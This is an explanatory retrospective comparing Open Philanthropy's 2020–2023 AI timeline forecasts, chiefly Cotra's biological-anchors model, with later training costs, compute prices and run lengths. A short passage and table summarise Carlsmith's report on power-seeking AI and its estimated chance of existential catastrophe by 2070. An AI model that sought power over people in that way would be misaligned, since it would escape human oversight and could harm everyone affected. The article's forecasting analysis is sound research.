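# How Open Philanthropy's 2020 to 2023 AI forecasts have fared against later developments

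## The reports, their dates and how the 2020 model works

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, funded work to reduce risks from advanced AI, among many other things. Between 2020 and 2023, a few of its researchers wrote long reports on when AI would transform the world and how fast the change would come. The two best known are Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when the computation needed to train a world-transforming AI would become affordable, and Tom Davidson's 2023 report on how quickly AI would improve once it could automate research, including research on AI itself.

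Open Philanthropy wanted dates to help it decide how to spend its money. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Cotra said its decisions depended most on whether there was a plausible case, at odds of tens of percent, that transformative AI could arrive within 10 to 20 years. Holden Karnofsky, then the organisation's chief executive, had written in 2016 that he put the chance at 10% or more within 20 years, which is why the year 2036 recurs in these reports. If the case held, the funder would move money towards AI risk and could make fairly specific bets on the institutions likely to build the technology and even on the kind of model they would train. If transformative AI was 40 to 80 years away, Cotra thought slower work would look better, such as reaching high-school students or influencing political parties.

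### The status of the reports

Cotra released her report as a draft in four Google documents. On the first page of the third part of *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she wrote that it was a work in progress and "does not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view". In her cover note, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she described the particular estimates as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the charts on social media. The project grew out of conversations with two technical advisers, Dario Amodei (now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic) and Paul Christiano, but she presented the conclusions as hers alone.

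Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the report who expected AI earlier, does not accept that the disclaimer settles the matter. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra and their colleague Joseph Carlsmith were representative of the organisation's view, and that this sort of worldview would govern the chances of a grant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. His account relies on memory, but there is firmer evidence in writing. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky called Cotra's method the forecast he found most informative on the subject, while warning that it rested on many uncertain estimates and had little history behind it. Open Philanthropy never adopted the numbers as its position, but the people who decided on grants took them seriously.

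### Units and definitions

The reports count computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The training compute of an AI model is the total number of FLOP that computers physically perform to train it. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model when Cotra wrote, took about 10²³ FLOP. Because these quantities vary so widely, the reports usually use orders of magnitude, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

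Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less training compute. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. If a laboratory uses ten times the FLOP of an earlier run, and its methods now need half the FLOP for a given result, it has used twenty times the effective compute.

All the forecasts below are of transformative AI or something closely related. Cotra used the term for software that would raise world economic growth about tenfold, to something like 20–30% a year, if people used it wherever that was profitable. She told Filan that an economy that now doubles roughly every 25 years would then double every two and a half. She defined the software by its effect on the world and not by its inner workings. She told Filan this was deliberate, because it let her colleagues avoid arguing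 about whether the software would be one unified program or whether it could love. She admitted that this made the definition less concrete, and for her calculations she pictured something narrower, a single trained model that would have this effect once many copies of it were at work. She thought such a model might be somewhat less capable than a human overall, with gaps in some areas and superhuman skill in others.

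### The forecasts

Three less famous documents are also relevant. Davidson (2021) estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He deliberately ignored all evidence about how close the field had come. Instead, he asked what someone should believe in 2021 if they had been isolated since 1956, when the field began, and had heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI.

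The textbook method is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of producing AGI. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 66, and the chance over the 16 years to 2036 is about 20%. Davidson rejected this because the rule implies a 50% chance of success in the first year. He set the first-year chance at 1 in 300 instead, based on a comparison of AGI with other ambitious technologies that a serious field had set out to build. This lowered the chance by 2036 to 4%. Counting trials by researcher-years raises it to 8%, and counting them by growth in compute raises it to 15%, because he expected both to grow quickly. His weighted estimate was 8%, and he considered 1% to 18% plausible.

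In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith broke the case for catastrophe from AI into six premises and gave each a probability. Only the first is about timing: by 2070, it will be possible and financially feasible to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes plans, and understands what it would mean to hold power over people. He gave this premise a probability of 65%. He chose 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted.

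The third is Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), in which she moved her own dates forward.

| Report | Date | Event | Headline forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, biological anchors | July 2020 (draft) | Training a transformative model becomes affordable | 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052, 78% by 2100 |
| Davidson, priors | March 2021 | AGI | 8% by 2036 (range 1–18%), 20% by 2100 (range 5–35%) |
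| Carlsmith, power-seeking AI | April 2021 | Powerful planning AI is feasible by 2070 | 65% |
| | | Existential catastrophe from such AI by 2070 | About 5%, raised to over 10% in May 2022 |
| Cotra, update | August 2022 | Transformative AI | Median about 2040 |
| Davidson, takeoff speeds | January 2023 | Full automation of the economy | 89% by 2100 |

The last row does not fully represent Davidson's second report, which mainly estimates the number of years between AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI able to do all of them.

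Several versions of the 2020 figures exist, but the differences between them are small compared with the uncertainty in the model. The table shows the model's output as given in *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"* (2022), a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The same output gives about 8% by 2030 and 47% by 2050. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In 2022, she described her personal view in 2020 as roughly 15% by 2036 with a median of about 2050, and added that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on another day or if the question had been framed differently. Karnofsky reported the result as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

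Cotra's method and Davidson's priors give similar probabilities for 2030 but very different ones for 2050. When Epoch AI compared them, the priors gave 6% by 2030 and 11% by 2050, while Cotra's method gave 8% and 47%. AGI as Davidson defines it is a more demanding target than transformative AI, which explains some of the gap, but surely not most of it. The gap comes mainly from Cotra's claim to know something about how much computation is required and when someone will be able to pay for it.

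### The 2020 model, step by step

Cotra told Filan that earlier writers in the tradition of Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil had made similar forecasts. They estimated the computing power of the human brain, extended the falling price of computation, and concluded that human-level AI would arrive when hardware that powerful became cheap, somewhere between 2010 and 2030. In her view, they left out the main expense, which is finding the program to run on that hardware. In modern machine learning, that means training a model, which takes vastly more computation than running it. In her report, she tries to estimate what that training would cost.

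Cotra first estimated how much training compute a transformative model would take if researchers had to build it with the algorithms of 2020. Her estimate is a probability distribution that combines six hypotheses, weighted by how plausible she found them. Each hypothesis is anchored to a biological quantity, such as the computation of a human brain or of all animal brains over evolutionary history, and covers a wide range of possible values. The weights add up to 90%. The other 10% is for the possibility that even the hypothesis with the highest compute requirement is too low, in which case she assumed no transformative AI this century.

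She also lowered the probabilities at the bottom of the distribution. In 2019, the AI company DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play the video game StarCraft, using about 10²³ FLOP at a cost of around $1 million. She argued that if that much computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it, or at least produced models of massive economic value. So she set the probability of a requirement below 10²³ FLOP to roughly zero and reduced the probabilities between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions at higher values. She told Filan that the model's answer to this first question still spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

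Algorithms improve, so a training run that would have needed a given number of FLOP in 2020 needs fewer in 2030. Cotra assumed that the compute requirement would halve every two to three years, depending on the hypothesis, with the total reduction capped at between one and five orders of magnitude.

The amount of computation a developer can afford is the number of FLOP a dollar buys multiplied by the number of dollars somebody is willing to spend. Cotra expected training runs to grow very fast up to 2025 and more slowly afterwards, so she started her long-run curves in that year, at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar and a largest training run of $1 billion, which gives 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. She assumed that from then on the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and spending would double every two years, until spending reached a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy,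 with that GDP growing at 3% a year. The spending figure covers only the final training run, not salaries or earlier experiments.

**The crossing.** For any given requirement there is a year in which the falling line meets the rising one. Write R for the requirement with 2020 algorithms, A(Y) for the training compute that a developer can afford in year Y, and E(Y) for the gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2020 and year Y. Training is affordable by year Y when

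R ÷ E(Y) ≤ A(Y), or equivalently R ≤ A(Y) × E(Y).

The product on the right is effective compute. The model's probability for a given year is therefore the share of the requirement distribution below that year's effective compute.

Cotra used a single projection for how much compute would be affordable and a broad probability distribution for how much would be required. The spread of dates in her result therefore comes almost entirely from uncertainty about the requirement, even though an error in projected prices or budgets would shift the whole curve.

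Cotra used the crossing as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI, knowing the two might not coincide. Developers might have the money for the computation but still lack the data or the training environments. Or they might get there more cheaply, by combining many specialised systems, before anyone could afford the single giant run. She expected the first kind of error to dominate in the early years, when there is little time to find a cheaper route, and the second late in the century. She guessed that the two would roughly cancel around the median.

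### A gap of twelve orders of magnitude

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, starts from GPT-3, which took 10²³ FLOP to train. If transformative AI needs 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, a value well inside Cotra's distribution, training it in 2020 would have cost 10¹⁸ dollars, because a dollar then bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Karnofsky gave the same figure, a "million trillion dollars", as the rough price of such training, which is far more than all the wealth in the world.

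The gap between 10²³ and 10³⁵ is twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, closing it takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Doubling time | Years to cross 12 orders of magnitude | Starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 9 months | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6x | 6½ months | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7x | 3½ months | 12 | 2032 |

The first row is close to Cotra's own long-run assumptions. A price that halves every two and a half years gives 1.32x a year, spending that doubles every two years gives 1.41x, and a requirement that halves every two and a half years (the middle of her range) gives another 1.32x. Their product is just under 2.5x a year.

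None of the three looks large by itself, and a forecaster could easily be somewhat off on each. But the errors multiply within a year and compound over the years, so the same gap can take three decades to close or little more than one. The growth rate also determines how much the uncertainty about the requirement matters. At 2.5x a year, each order of magnitude takes two and a half years, so the 22 orders of magnitude in Cotra's distribution would span 55 years, whereas at 10.7x each takes less than a year and the whole distribution spans about 21.

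The growth rates in Cotra's model change over time. The path below uses her inputs from 2025 on, again for a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. For simplicity, each trend runs straight until it reaches its ceiling, whereas her curves bend gradually. The path also assumes that American GDP in 2020 was $21 trillion.

| Year | Requirement (FLOP) | FLOP per dollar | Largest run | Affordable (FLOP) | Remaining gap |
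|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.5 × 10³⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 60 million times |
| 2030 | 6 × 10³³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $6 billion | 9 × 10²⁷ | 700,000 times |
| 2035 | 1.6 × 10³³ | 6 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ | 8,000 times |
| 2040 | 4 × 10³² | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $180 billion | 5 × 10³⁰ | 85 times |
| 2045 | 1 × 10³² | 1 × 10²⁰ | $440 billion | 4.5 × 10³¹ | 2 times |
| 2050 | 2.4 × 10³¹ | 4 × 10²⁰ | $510 billion | 2 × 10³² | crossed |

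The lines meet around 2046, a few years earlier than constant growth of 2.5x a year would suggest, because spending jumps before 2025. Some of that gain is lost in the early 2040s, when spending reaches 1% of GDP. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, and growth in effective compute slows from about 2.5x a year to 1.8x. In Cotra's version, where the curves bend, the lines would meet somewhat later.

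If the requirement were 10³¹ instead, the same arithmetic would put the crossing at about 2035. Repeating this calculation for every requirement in the distribution, and weighting each resulting year by that requirement's probability, gives a complete forecast like the one Cotra published. Her curve flattens out below 100% because some of the requirements she considered possible are too large for any plausible budget to meet before 2100, and because the 10% she had set aside never leads to a crossing.

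Cotra published two alternative versions alongside her best guess, one with conservative inputs and one with aggressive ones. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an essay that checks Karnofsky's use of the report, lists all three. The conservative version has a median of 2090 and gives a 2% chance that transformative AI will be affordable by 2036. The aggressive version has a median of 2040 and gives a 45% chance by 2036, compared with 18% in the best guess. Cotra considered 2040 and 2090 the outer limits for a reasonable median.

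Changes to the inputs can also offset each other. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander changed several at once. He cut the spending ceiling to 0.1% of GDP, assumed slower economic growth, a slower fall in the price of computation and faster algorithmic progress, and reweighted the six hypotheses according to his own judgment. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, because the faster algorithmic progress partly offset the slower hardware progress and lower spending. A forecast can therefore land near the right date with several wrong inputs, so a correct median is little reassurance until the inputs have been checked.

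### What the model leaves out

Some of the omissions were deliberate. Cotra did not model "the possibility of exogenous events halting the normal progress of AI research", a phrase from the 2020 report that a reader quotes in the comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. Such events would include a treaty or law that slowed AI down, a war, or some other global catastrophe. The reader pointed out that if regulation ends up delaying AI by 20 years, every timeline that assumed no regulation will look bad in hindsight, because it left out perhaps the largest factor. He accepted that a conditional forecast is not misleading as long as its author states the condition, which Cotra had done. Her dates assume that nobody deliberately stops or slows the work, so a delay through policy would not by itself show that her numbers for computation were wrong.

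The model also leaves out the effect AI could have on the model's inputs. Spending, computing prices and algorithms all follow curves fixed in advance, regardless of what AI systems can do in the intervening years. Karnofsky wrote that systems well short of transformative could earn a great deal of money, or help researchers make computation cheaper and more efficient, and that either would bring forward the training run that produces transformative AI. He gave this as one reason to suspect that the report was too conservative. Davidson built his 2023 model largely to include this feedback.

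Cotra defines transformative AI by what the software would do to growth if people used it wherever that was profitable, and her model estimates when someone could first afford to train it. The model leaves out the time firms would need to buy the software, reorganise around it and get permission to use it. World growth of 20–30% a year could therefore begin years after the model's date without contradicting the forecast. This makes the forecast harder to check, because that jump in growth would be the most visible sign of transformative AI.

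## Spending on the largest training runs

Cotra's spending forecast covers only the final training run of the most expensive model, in 2020 dollars. A run counts from the day a developer completes it, even if the developer keeps the model secret. She started from AlphaStar, at about $1 million, and guessed that companies such as Google had already completed unreleased runs costing $2–8 million. She thought someone would probably finish a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021, and she expected the largest run to cost $1 billion in 2025.

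*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar's comparison of Cotra's inputs with those from a forecasting tournament, quotes Cotra's reasons for her spending forecast. Growing from $1 million to $1 billion in five years requires spending to double every six months, or quadruple every year. Cotra thought this was consistent with the recent pace and the resources of companies like Google. She also thought excitement about deep learning was high enough for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run even if it produced only promising research or modest commercial value.

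For the years after 2025, she estimated spending in 2040 and worked backwards. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and large technology companies were worth roughly ten times their cash. A company that could borrow 10–50% of its market value would have another $100–500 billion. She concluded that by 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model. The whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, might cost two to ten times as much as the final training run, so she settled on about $100 billion for that run. To grow from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040, spending must double every 2.3 years, which she rounded to two.

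Ajeya Cotra based her spending ceiling of 1% of GDP on two American megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme about 3.6%, spread over its four peak years.

In 2023, Davidson calculated the same quantity by multiplying world output by the share of it spent on chips, and then by the share of those chips that the largest training run uses. Each share grows at its own rate up to a ceiling, and grows faster after "wake-up", the moment when investors and governments recognize AI's value. In his model, a training run can become more expensive because the world buys more chips or because a developer devotes more of the existing chips to a single model. Cotra's single spending curve does not separate these two factors, which have moved very differently since 2024.

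### What the largest runs cost

GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, cost about $50 million. Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, from the size of the cluster, because the evidence on that was better than the evidence on FLOP. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The geometric means of those ranges are roughly 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 an hour, which give a cost of just under $400 million. The low ends give $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion, so the estimate could be wrong by a factor of about three in either direction.

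The table compares these costs with Cotra's path and the tournament's median forecasts. The Cotra figures for 2026, 2030 and 2050 follow from her growth rates and ceiling.

| Year | Cotra (2020) | Superforecasters (2022) | Most expensive known run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $20 million | | $4.6 million (GPT-3) |
| 2021 | $80 million | | |
| 2022 | | | $50 million (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | | $35 million | $400 million (GPT-4.5) |
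| 2025 | $1 billion | | |
| 2026 | $1.4 billion | | Hundreds of millions |
| 2030 | $6 billion | $100 million | |
| 2040 | $100 billion | | |
| 2050 | $510 billion | $300 million | |

Training costs rose by a factor of 87 in the four years from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5, or about 3x a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found a similar rate of about 3.1x a year between 2009 and July 2022, with a 90% interval of roughly 2.3x to 3.6x. A narrower method, which includes only the most compute-intensive models since 2016 and spreads the price of the chips over their working life, puts growth at 2.4x a year, which would lead to a billion-dollar training run by 2027.

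The figures for the last two years are harder to reconcile. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, puts growth in training costs at 3.5x a year. But Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch's own database and finds that it cost only about ten times as much in July 2026 as GPT-4 did in 2023, which is growth of 2x a year. That still puts it in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Growth of 3.5x a year over the same 40 months would have multiplied the cost by about 65, to billions of dollars.

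Part of the difference probably comes from method, since a trend fitted through many models since 2020 can stay steep after the record cost has stopped rising. Missing data may also contribute, because Poleg's line rises only when Epoch can estimate the cost of a new record-holder, and the leading companies disclose little about their training. But there was also a real pause. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5, its 2025 flagship, than for GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found it could gain more from the later stages of training, but had not yet worked out how to scale them up. Epoch expected the next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

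### The superforecasters of 2022

Cotra's $1 billion forecast looked too high to many careful people at the time. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast catastrophic risks and related trends. Eighty were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests, and just over 30 of those superforecasters answered the question on the compute cost of the largest AI experiment.

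The superforecasters' median forecast for spending on the largest training run was $35 million by the end of 2024. Their medians for 2030 and 2050 were reportedly $100 million and $300 million. The 2050 figure fits the 8.4-year doubling time that Hadshar derived from the 2024 and 2050 forecasts, since $35 million growing at that rate for 26 years reaches about $300 million. The superforecasters also gave high-end estimates, which they thought had only a 5% chance of being too low. The median of those was $70 million for 2024, doubling every 6.7 years. At that rate, spending would reach $1 billion in about 2050, a level Cotra forecast for 2025.

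Those who forecast low spending had plausible reasons. One team pointed out that the trend of the 2010s implied a cost of $200 million to $1.5 billion for the largest experiment of 2021, but GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million, so the trend seemed to have broken. Others noted that Meta and Google were cutting costs, or argued that developers were running short of text to train on and would build smaller models. Several expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the cost of any move to larger models. Low forecasters generally multiplied the current cost by a modest factor, while high forecasters started, as Cotra had, from what companies and governments could afford.

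The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the investment boom, which partly explains why the forecasts were too low. But Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and the GPT-4 run, which OpenAI had not yet announced, cost more than the forecasters' 2024 median in the year they were writing. Two years later, GPT-4.5 cost more than their median for 2050. The low spending forecasts also affect the dates, because Hadshar found that spending growth explained more of the gap between Cotra's results and those implied by the superforecasters' numbers than any other input she could compare.

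### Final runs, research and construction

OpenAI's compute bill for 2024 was about $7 billion, some 17 times the cost of the GPT-4.5 run. Epoch AI estimated the bill from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research, a cost that was spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it put research at $2 billion, and research and training together at $5 billion. The documents dated from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

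About a tenth of that $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest paid for smaller-scale experiments, synthetic data, and models it never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) checks whether OpenAI was unusual by comparing it with two much smaller Chinese developers, using their stock-market filings. Final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Three companies are a small sample, and the error bars are wide. These are shares of dollars spent, and final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

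Research spending kept rising while growth in the final training runs paused. OpenAI's spending on research compute went from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final run that year was smaller. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

Most available figures for 2026 combine spending on research with spending on serving customers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same period of 2025, according to Sacra, an investor research site. More than half of the 2026 amount, $9.9 billion, came in the third quarter. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI's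 *The finances of AI*, compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI.

It is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's compute bill is for research. R&D World reports that the company spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, but that figure includes salaries and other costs, and it exceeds the entire compute bill for the period, about $8.9 billion. Research compute must have cost less than $8.9 billion, and probably much less, because Anthropic also needed compute to serve a fast-growing number of customers.

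Spending on construction is larger still. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for the year, some of it for leases and power contracts that will provide computing only later. Epoch AI later estimated that AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year. Anthropic, which has mostly rented its computing, now intends to set up its own data centres. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) takes its total for compute spending from the company's stock-market filing.

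| What is counted | 2024 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Final run of one model | $400 million (GPT-4.5) | Hundreds of millions (to July 2026) |
| Research compute, one company | $5 billion (OpenAI) | $9 billion (OpenAI, 2025, projected) |
| All compute, one company | $7 billion (OpenAI) | $50 billion (OpenAI, 2026) |
| Construction, largest cloud companies | | Nearly $700 billion (2026) |

The figures in this table differ so widely partly because the same machines can appear in several rows. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build. If it lasts five years, a single training run that fills it for three months uses a twentieth of its life, or about $1.9 billion of that cost. The choice between these two figures can make AI spending appear to have exploded or to have lagged.

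Published scorecards also sometimes measure different things. Astral Codex Ten relays a comparison by a critic, Crox, who concluded from Epoch's data that Cotra and Davidson had both underestimated the growth of effective compute. Crox's figure for willingness to spend covers chips and data centres, and treats the length of training runs as a separate factor. Cotra forecast the cost of a single run, so any gap between her number and Crox's is partly due to their different definitions.

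### Which parts were close, early or late

Cotra expected a $20 million training run by 2020 and an $80 million run by 2021, but both came later. GPT-3 cost less than a quarter of the 2020 figure, and GPT-4 still cost less than $80 million a year after the 2021 deadline. She allowed for secret runs several times larger than the published ones, and such a run could make her 2020 figure correct, but no evidence of one has turned up.

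By 2024, known spending had nearly caught up with Cotra's forecast. On a curve that doubles every six months and reaches $1 billion in mid-2025, a run finishing in September 2024 would cost about $350 million. GPT-4.5 probably finished that month, and its $400 million cost was worth about $330 million in 2020 dollars, slightly more than the $300 million in Cotra's conservative forecast for 2025. In August 2022 she said that a fall in technology shares made a billion-dollar run by 2025 seem a little less likely, and no such run is known to have happened by then.

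A $1 billion training run may have happened since. If OpenAI divided its $50 billion of compute spending for 2026 as it did its compute spending for 2024, the final runs of its released models would cost about $3.4 billion in total, and one of them could easily have passed $1 billion. This estimate extrapolates from a single year's accounts, and the share spent on final runs may have fallen. But a delay of a year or two is small in a forecast that runs to 2100.

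Cotra's forecast growth rate after 2025 looks too slow, at least for total compute budgets. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise 1.4x a year, but the two companies with the best figures are increasing their total compute spending 3x and 4x a year. Growth that fast cannot last until 2040, so her forecast of $100 billion for that year could still be right even if spending rises much faster at first. According to public estimates, spending on the final training run has hardly grown since 2024, so it is too early to judge the 1.4x forecast fairly.

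Cotra guessed too low when she estimated that a whole project, including salaries and data, would cost two to ten times as much as the final training run. In 2024, OpenAI's research compute alone cost about 12 times as much as GPT-4.5, although some of it was used for other models. If that ratio held, a $100 billion run in 2040 would come with more than $1 trillion of research compute, several times what she thought a company could raise. Developers must therefore be able to afford more than the final run, which is a reason to move her dates later, although budgets have also grown faster than she expected, which is a reason to move them earlier.

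No training run is close to the ceiling of 1% of GDP, which Epoch AI put at $233 billion for the American economy of 2021. The largest cloud companies together spend about three times that a year, a larger annual share of GDP than the Manhattan Project or Apollo took. That money is spread over many data centres, however, and most of it is for purposes other than training a single model. Epoch thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. In Davidson's terms, the share of world output spent on chips has risen sharply, without a similar rise in the share of those chips used for the largest run.

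## The price of computation and the size of training runs

How much training compute a dollar buys depends on the speed of the chip, the price of an hour of its time, and the share of its theoretical speed that a real training run achieves, known as utilisation. Cotra's reference chip was Nvidia's V100, which can perform about 10¹⁴ operations per second and rented for about $1 an hour. She assumed utilisation of about a third. A dollar then bought

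10¹⁴ × 3,600 seconds × ⅓ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP,

which is close to the round figure of 10¹⁷ that she used for 2020.

### Cotra's price forecast and her correction

Cotra expected FLOP per dollar to double every two and a half years, or grow by 32% a year. Hadshar quotes her reasons. In the decade to 2018 it had doubled more slowly, about every three and a half years, which Cotra thought probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But she did not want to extend one slow decade far into the future, because the faster trend before it had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change in the type of hardware. A technical adviser also told her that Nvidia's next chip, the A100, was a big enough improvement to fit a doubling time of two to two and a half years.

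She expected a one-time gain of about 6x within five to ten years, as manufacturers designed chips specifically for deep learning. About 3x would come from spending less on moving data and 2x from calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. In the longer term, she thought optical computing or another new kind of hardware would probably keep prices falling. She capped the improvement at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, a level that her growth rate would not reach until the late 2070s.

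Cotra called her hardware forecasts the estimates in her report "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had not read the semiconductor industry's own forecasts or interviewed any hardware experts. She considered them fairly solid until about 2040 and uncertain after that.

In August 2022 she concluded that her starting point had been almost ten times too low, for three reasons:

- The V100 dated from 2018 and was on its way out. The A100, released just after she finished her report, did two to three times as much per dollar.
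- She had used a public rental price, and big companies paid two to three times less.
- Utilisation had risen from about a third to about a half.

Multiplying the midpoints of the ranges, 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, gives about 9.4. She kept the doubling time, which she understood had roughly held, though she had not looked into it deeply. Her forecast for 2025 therefore rose from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, a gain that falling prices alone would take eight years to produce at her rate. In the earlier example of a 10³⁵ FLOP requirement, the correction moves the crossing from about 2046 to about 2042.

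The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were more pessimistic. Their median forecast for 2024 was equivalent to 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, with a doubling time of 4.1 years from then to 2050. Hadshar attributes most of the difference in level to the question, which asked for a chip's retail price at launch and so excluded bulk discounts. On one team, five of the eight forecasters also started from an outdated Wikipedia article and predicted future prices higher than those already available.

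### What a dollar bought in practice

Dividing a training run's FLOP by its cost gives the FLOP per dollar that its developer actually got. For GPT-4.5, the midpoints of Epoch AI's estimates (63,000 H100 chips running for 122 days) imply about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and ran at a third of that rate. For Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, Epoch AI estimates 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) puts the cost of the Grok 4 run at about $500 million.

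| Year | Cotra's 2020 forecast (FLOP per dollar) | With her 2022 correction | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 × 10¹⁷ | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁶ (GPT-3) |
| 2022 | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁷ (GPT-4.5) |
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1 × 10¹⁸ (Grok 4) |

By 2025 the original forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5, and the corrected one was too high by a factor of nearly 4. Costs and FLOP are both estimates, so either factor could easily be off by a factor of two, but it seems the correction was too large. The superforecasters' 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2024 is very close to the figure for GPT-4.5, although they were answering a different question.

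Hadshar, using an Epoch estimate for 2023, concluded instead that Cotra's corrected figure would prove more accurate than the superforecasters'. The disagreement may result from counting different costs. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, or about 9 × 10¹⁰ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Over four years of constant use at one-third utilisation, that comes to nearly 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, almost exactly Cotra's corrected forecast. But this counts only the chip, and a developer also pays for servers, networking, buildings, electricity and idle time, and often for a cloud company's profit.

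Cotra's growth rate fits the older data on graphics chips but looks too slow for the AI chips sold since 2023. Epoch AI earlier combined two datasets of graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, which matches her rate. For chips commonly used in machine learning, it doubled closer to every two years. Epoch's 2026 analysis covers 24 AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025, and divides the total performance sold in each quarter by the total spent. It found that performance per dollar grew 49% a year after inflation (90% interval: 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years.

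That rate comes from only three years of data, and growth was very uneven. Performance per dollar rose just 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while companies were buying Nvidia's H100 in huge numbers, then roughly doubled each year as they switched to its successor, Blackwell. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year. The analysis also uses theoretical peak speeds, and it prices Google's and Amazon's in-house chips at close to manufacturing cost, which makes their performance per dollar look higher. Even so, growth of 40% or more is clearly faster than Cotra's 32%.

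### The length of training runs

Developers can also get more FLOP out of the same chips by running them longer. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. It attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

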